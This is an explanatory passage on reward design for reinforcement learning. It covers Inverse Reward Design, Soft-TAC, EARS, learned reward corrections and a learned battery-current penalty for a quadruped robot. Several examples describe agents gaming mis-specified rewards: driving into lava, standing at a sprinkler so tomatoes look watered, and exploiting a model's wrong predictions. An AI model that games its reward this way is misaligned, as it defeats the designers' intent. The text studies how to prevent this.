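*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) keeps the engineer's formula but changes how the robot interprets it. Designers choose weights with certain situations in mind, so the weights are good evidence of their intent in those situations and weak evidence elsewhere.

In the paper's main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer's test map has no lava, so the reward has no meaningful weight for it. A robot that optimizes this reward as written may later drive into lava.

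The method considers many sets of weights w that the designer could have meant, and gives each a probability:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward. A feature is a reward component before weighting, and φ lists the feature totals, such as the number of steps on grass, that a robot collects when it follows the written reward on the test map. w·φ is therefore the return of that behaviour under w. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so giving all behaviours a high return does not make w more probable. The constant β reflects how skilled the designer is assumed to be.

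The test map has no lava, so the lava total in φ is zero. Changing the lava weight therefore does not change w·φ or Z(w), and weights of −10, 0 and +10 stay as probable as before. The grass weight did affect the robot's route on the test map, so its written value is informative.

This uncertainty alone does not make the robot cautious. In an invented example, reaching the target adds 20 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. A short route takes six steps, two of them over lava, and a detour takes ten.

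| Lava weight | Return of short route | Return of detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | 10 |
| 0, as written | 14 | 10 |
| +10 | 34 | 10 |
| Average of the three | 14 | 10 |
| Worst of the three | −6 | 10 |

A robot that maximises the average return still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make it choose the route with the best worst-case return, which is the detour around the lava. The same rule also makes the robot avoid unexpected things that are harmless or valuable, such as a pot of gold.

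The worst case also depends on the reference point. If the engineer measured both routes relative to the short one, the short route would always score 0 and the detour could score as low as −24, so the robot would cross the lava. The researchers got the best results by measuring against the average feature values on the test map.

On small grid maps with 5 per cent lava, their robot entered lava less often than a literal one, even when it had 50 raw sensor readings and no feature for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

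The designer only has to supply the reward and a model of the test environment. The formula stays readable, but an engineer can no longer predict the robot's behaviour from the written weights alone. The method is likely to fail if no combination of the features can express the intent, for example if the robot sees terrain only as colour values. It also assumes the reward works well in the situations the designer had in mind. Many of the experts' rewards for the food-and-water task failed in some layouts, and the method could infer the wrong intent from such a reward.

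### Learning the weights of known features

Because tuning by hand was still laborious with the trajectory alignment coefficient as a guide, Muslimani and colleagues wrote a program that learns the weights by maximising the coefficient. The coefficient counts correctly ranked pairs, and a small change in a weight usually leaves that count the same, so a learning algorithm can't tell which way to adjust. Their method, Soft-TAC, replaces the count with a smooth score:

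Soft-TAC = average of tanh(αD)

D is the return of the preferred trajectory minus the return of the other one. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 as D increases, and α sets how steeply. With α = 1, the score is 0.10 when D is 0.1, 0.96 when D is 2 and almost −1 when D is −5. The curve is nearly flat at D = −5, so a badly misranked pair hardly affects the weights. Bradley-Terry fitting, the usual method for preferences, adjusts most strongly for the pairs it misranks most badly, so a few mistaken answers can cancel out many good ones.

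The researchers learned all eight Lunar Lander weights from one person's 148 judgements. Agents trained with these weights landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Bradley-Terry fitting, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rewards that people tuned by hand using the coefficient did about as well. Learning the weights saved work, but agents trained with the benchmark's own well-tuned reward landed on the pad 100 per cent of the time.

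In Gran Turismo 7, they learned only the weights relevant to a chosen driving style and kept the rest fixed.

| Style | Component | Existing weight | Bradley-Terry | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Progress | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Aggressive | Overtaking | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Aggressive | Collision penalty | 0.5 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Timid | Overtaking | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid | Collision penalty | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

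For the fast style, the researchers used lap times to label 1,429 pairs. The average lap over 552 cars took 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC and 276.0 with the existing reward. The other two styles needed 118 pairs. Aggressive agents hit other cars and left the track more often than agents trained on the existing reward, but they did not finish significantly higher. An engineer could have predicted the extra contact from the table, because the collision penalty had almost disappeared, but could not have predicted it this way with a reward network.

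The method assumes that the features are sufficient. If an important one is missing, some judgements may contradict every set of weights. Soft-TAC will largely ignore these judgements, as it ignores careless answers, which protects the weights from noise but can also hide the missing feature. Engineers can look for signs of it in the pairs that the learned reward still misranks. If the landings people rejected in those pairs were all rough, for example, the reward may need a term for impact.

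### Learning weights from imagined outcomes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, automate the choice of features as well. Their method, EARS, learns a reward without running the controller or a simulator:

1. One language model plays a person affected by the controller and another plays a facilitator. They discuss the task and the available measurements, agree on a small set of features, and write each as a Python function. They also estimate the range of each feature's total over a run.
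2. A program invents trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature from its range. It does not generate any states or actions.
3. It selects a pair that differs in at most two totals and whose ranking is most uncertain given the earlier answers.
4. A judge chooses the better one, and the program updates the weights. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

One of the test tasks is a pandemic, in which the controller sets the level of restrictions 192 times. Here is a possible comparison, with invented numbers:

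| Total over the run | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population critically ill | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Severity of restrictions | 120 | 40 |
| Changes of level | 10 | 10 |

The first row corresponds to an average of about 0.1 per cent of the population critically ill in A and 0.4 per cent in B. Let c be the penalty per unit of critical illness and s the penalty per unit of severity. The changes of level cancel out, so the penalties to compare are 0.2c + 120s for A and 0.8c + 40s for B. If the judge prefers B, 0.6c must be less than 80s, so c is less than about 133s.

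If the illness total in B is now 1.2 and the judge prefers A, c must be more than 80 times s. Together, the two answers put the ratio of c to s between 80 and 133. One of the study's pandemic rewards uses penalties of 10 and 0.1, a ratio of 100, which is consistent with both answers.

The researchers tested EARS on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway traffic, with two target rewards for each. They used the trajectory alignment coefficient to measure how well the learned reward ranked 500 simulated trajectories. The main baseline was a language model that wrote a whole reward from a description of the goals. For EARS, a language model used the same description to judge the imagined pairs. One version of the description resembled what a careful person might write, and the other described the target reward in much more detail.

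| Target reward | Direct writing, ordinary description | EARS, ordinary description | Direct writing, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, no political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, patient's health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost of treatment | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.27 | About 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
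| Traffic, speed alone | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The sixth target adds a political penalty for tightening restrictions while infections are low. With the detailed description, EARS scored 0.32 on this target, and direct writing scored no more than 0.14.

In another test, a simulated judge based on the target reward answered 2,000 questions. EARS then scored 0.73 on the pandemic target with the political cost and 0.94 on the one without it. The researchers had fitted this judge to the same 500 trajectories they used for scoring, which probably inflated these scores.

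They also compared EARS with two neural networks that learned from preferences between simulated trajectories. EARS needed far fewer preferences than one and usually matched or beat the other. Much of this advantage may come from EARS's compact features, since the networks worked from raw measurements. When EARS used raw measurements too, its scores on the two insulin targets fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07.

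The researchers did not train policies on the learned rewards, and in the Lunar Lander results a coefficient around 0.7 occurred with both success and failure. They also did not test human judges, who may struggle to compare impossible outcomes, such as an epidemic with no restrictions and no illness.

The finished reward is a weighted sum of named functions, so an engineer can read and check it like a hand-written one. But a missing feature is harder to notice than when people watch video, because the judge sees only the totals for the chosen features. If the language models never propose political cost as a feature, two policies that differ only in political cost will look identical, however many comparisons the judge makes. Someone therefore needs to review the list of features before the comparisons begin.

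### Adding a learned correction

In their 2025 work on repairing rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the whole written formula and add a correction:

repaired reward = written reward + g

The correction g is a neural network that gives a number for each transition. In each round, a judge compares trajectories from the current policy with trajectories from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Even an untrained reference policy worked about as well. The network then minimises the sum of three quantities:

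- the usual error in predicting the judge's choices
- the squared correction to both trajectories, for pairs that the written reward ranked correctly
- the squared correction to the preferred trajectory, for pairs that it ranked wrongly

Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 to a run in which a car blocks a ramp and 8 to one in which it merges, but the judge prefers merging. Either adding 3 to the merging run or subtracting 3 from the blocking run would fix the ranking. Training penalises the addition, so the network tends to learn the subtraction. This is useful when the preferred run comes from a mediocre reference policy, because raising that run's reward would encourage the next policy to copy it, while lowering the reward for blocking leaves the policy free to try something else.

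The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks and on a small grid where a robot has to water tomatoes. The grid's hand-written reward also gives credit for standing at a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic.

After two rounds, the repaired reward produced better policies than every alternative on three of the four tasks and matched learning from scratch on the fourth, traffic. On the tomato grid, two rounds took 722 comparisons. Learning a reward from scratch was still failing there after 1,800 comparisons, because the learned network rewarded the robot for entering any square with a tomato, so the robot stayed at one plant.

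The repair needed fewer comparisons than learning from scratch, but it still needed many, and a program with access to the true reward made all of them. The 6,241 pandemic comparisons came from only 158 trajectories, so a person who could rank those trajectories consistently would provide similar information with much less work.

The method can also stop too early, as in this invented example:

| Behaviour | Written reward | True value |
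|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 10 | 0 |
| Acceptable behaviour | 8 | 6 |
| Reference policy | 5 | 4 |
| Best behaviour | 3 | 9 |

The first round lowers the exploit's reward below 5, so the next policy chooses the acceptable behaviour. The judge prefers this behaviour to the reference policy's, and the written reward also scores it higher. The correction therefore stops changing, and the policy never tries the best behaviour. The researchers prove only that, under idealised assumptions, once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy.

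The repair worked less well when the judge's answers were much noisier. It also failed to reach near-optimal performance on the tomato grid when the starting reward was a random network with no information about the task. On the insulin task, new policies trained on the repaired reward did well at first but got worse when training continued for much longer, so an engineer who reuses a repaired reward also has to watch how long training runs.

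The written terms stay readable, and engineers can log the learned correction g as one extra component to see where it is large, though not why. Because g depends directly on the state, it can make up for a missing feature if the state includes the relevant information and the comparisons expose the problem. But a wrong correction can cancel a written term. If g were +200 at a fall, it would erase a 200-point fall penalty. *Residual Reward Models* limits the size of a similar learned correction, but a limit can also leave a large error in the written reward only partly corrected.

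### Learning a component the simulator cannot supply

Sometimes engineers know exactly what they want to measure, but the simulator can't calculate it. Battery power, for example, depends on details of the motors and their electronics that common robot simulators leave out. Engineers usually substitute a formula that adds each motor's mechanical power to the heat produced by its torque.

In *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, Nai, You and colleagues (2025) replaced this formula with a neural network that predicts battery current from the motors' torques and speeds. They trained the network on recordings of a trained policy running on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. They then trained the policy further in simulation, with the predicted current as a penalty alongside the hand-written terms. They tested the six most promising policies on the robot, added the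 new recordings to the data and repeated the process, for four rounds in total.

The table shows how much less power the best policies used than the original one, after subtracting the power the robot draws when its motors are idle.

| Walking speed | Hand-written energy formula | Learned current model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 11.8% | 28.4% |
| 0.8 m/s | 6.2% | 27.0% |
| 1.1 m/s | 5.0% | 24.2% |

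Both methods had 24 policies tested on the robot, but the learned version could use each round of tests to improve the next, while the formula's policies all came from a single round of training. Some of the learned version's advantage may therefore come from this repeated testing. The formula's predictions are more direct evidence against it. Among the tested policies, larger predicted savings generally went with smaller real ones, and many policies that the formula predicted would save power used more. The learned model's predictions correlated positively with the real savings, though imperfectly.

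Training can lead a policy to movements for which the current model wrongly predicts low power. Nai and colleagues therefore limited how far each round of training could move the policy from its starting point. They also chose the final policy by its measured power consumption, so they would not mistake a false prediction for a saving, though it could still waste a round of training.

The method needs a current sensor and time on the robot, but no human preferences. The four rounds produced 384,000 samples, or just over two hours of data at 50 readings a second. The researchers also had to try several weights for the power penalty in every round. They tested one robot on flat ground, so the model may need new data for stairs or a different machine.

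Engineers can't interpret the network's internal calculation, but they can check the current it predicts against a meter. The network's only inputs are torques and joint speeds, so it can miss other causes of high current. If its predictions drift from the meter readings, engineers know which component to retrain and can leave the rest of the reward unchanged.
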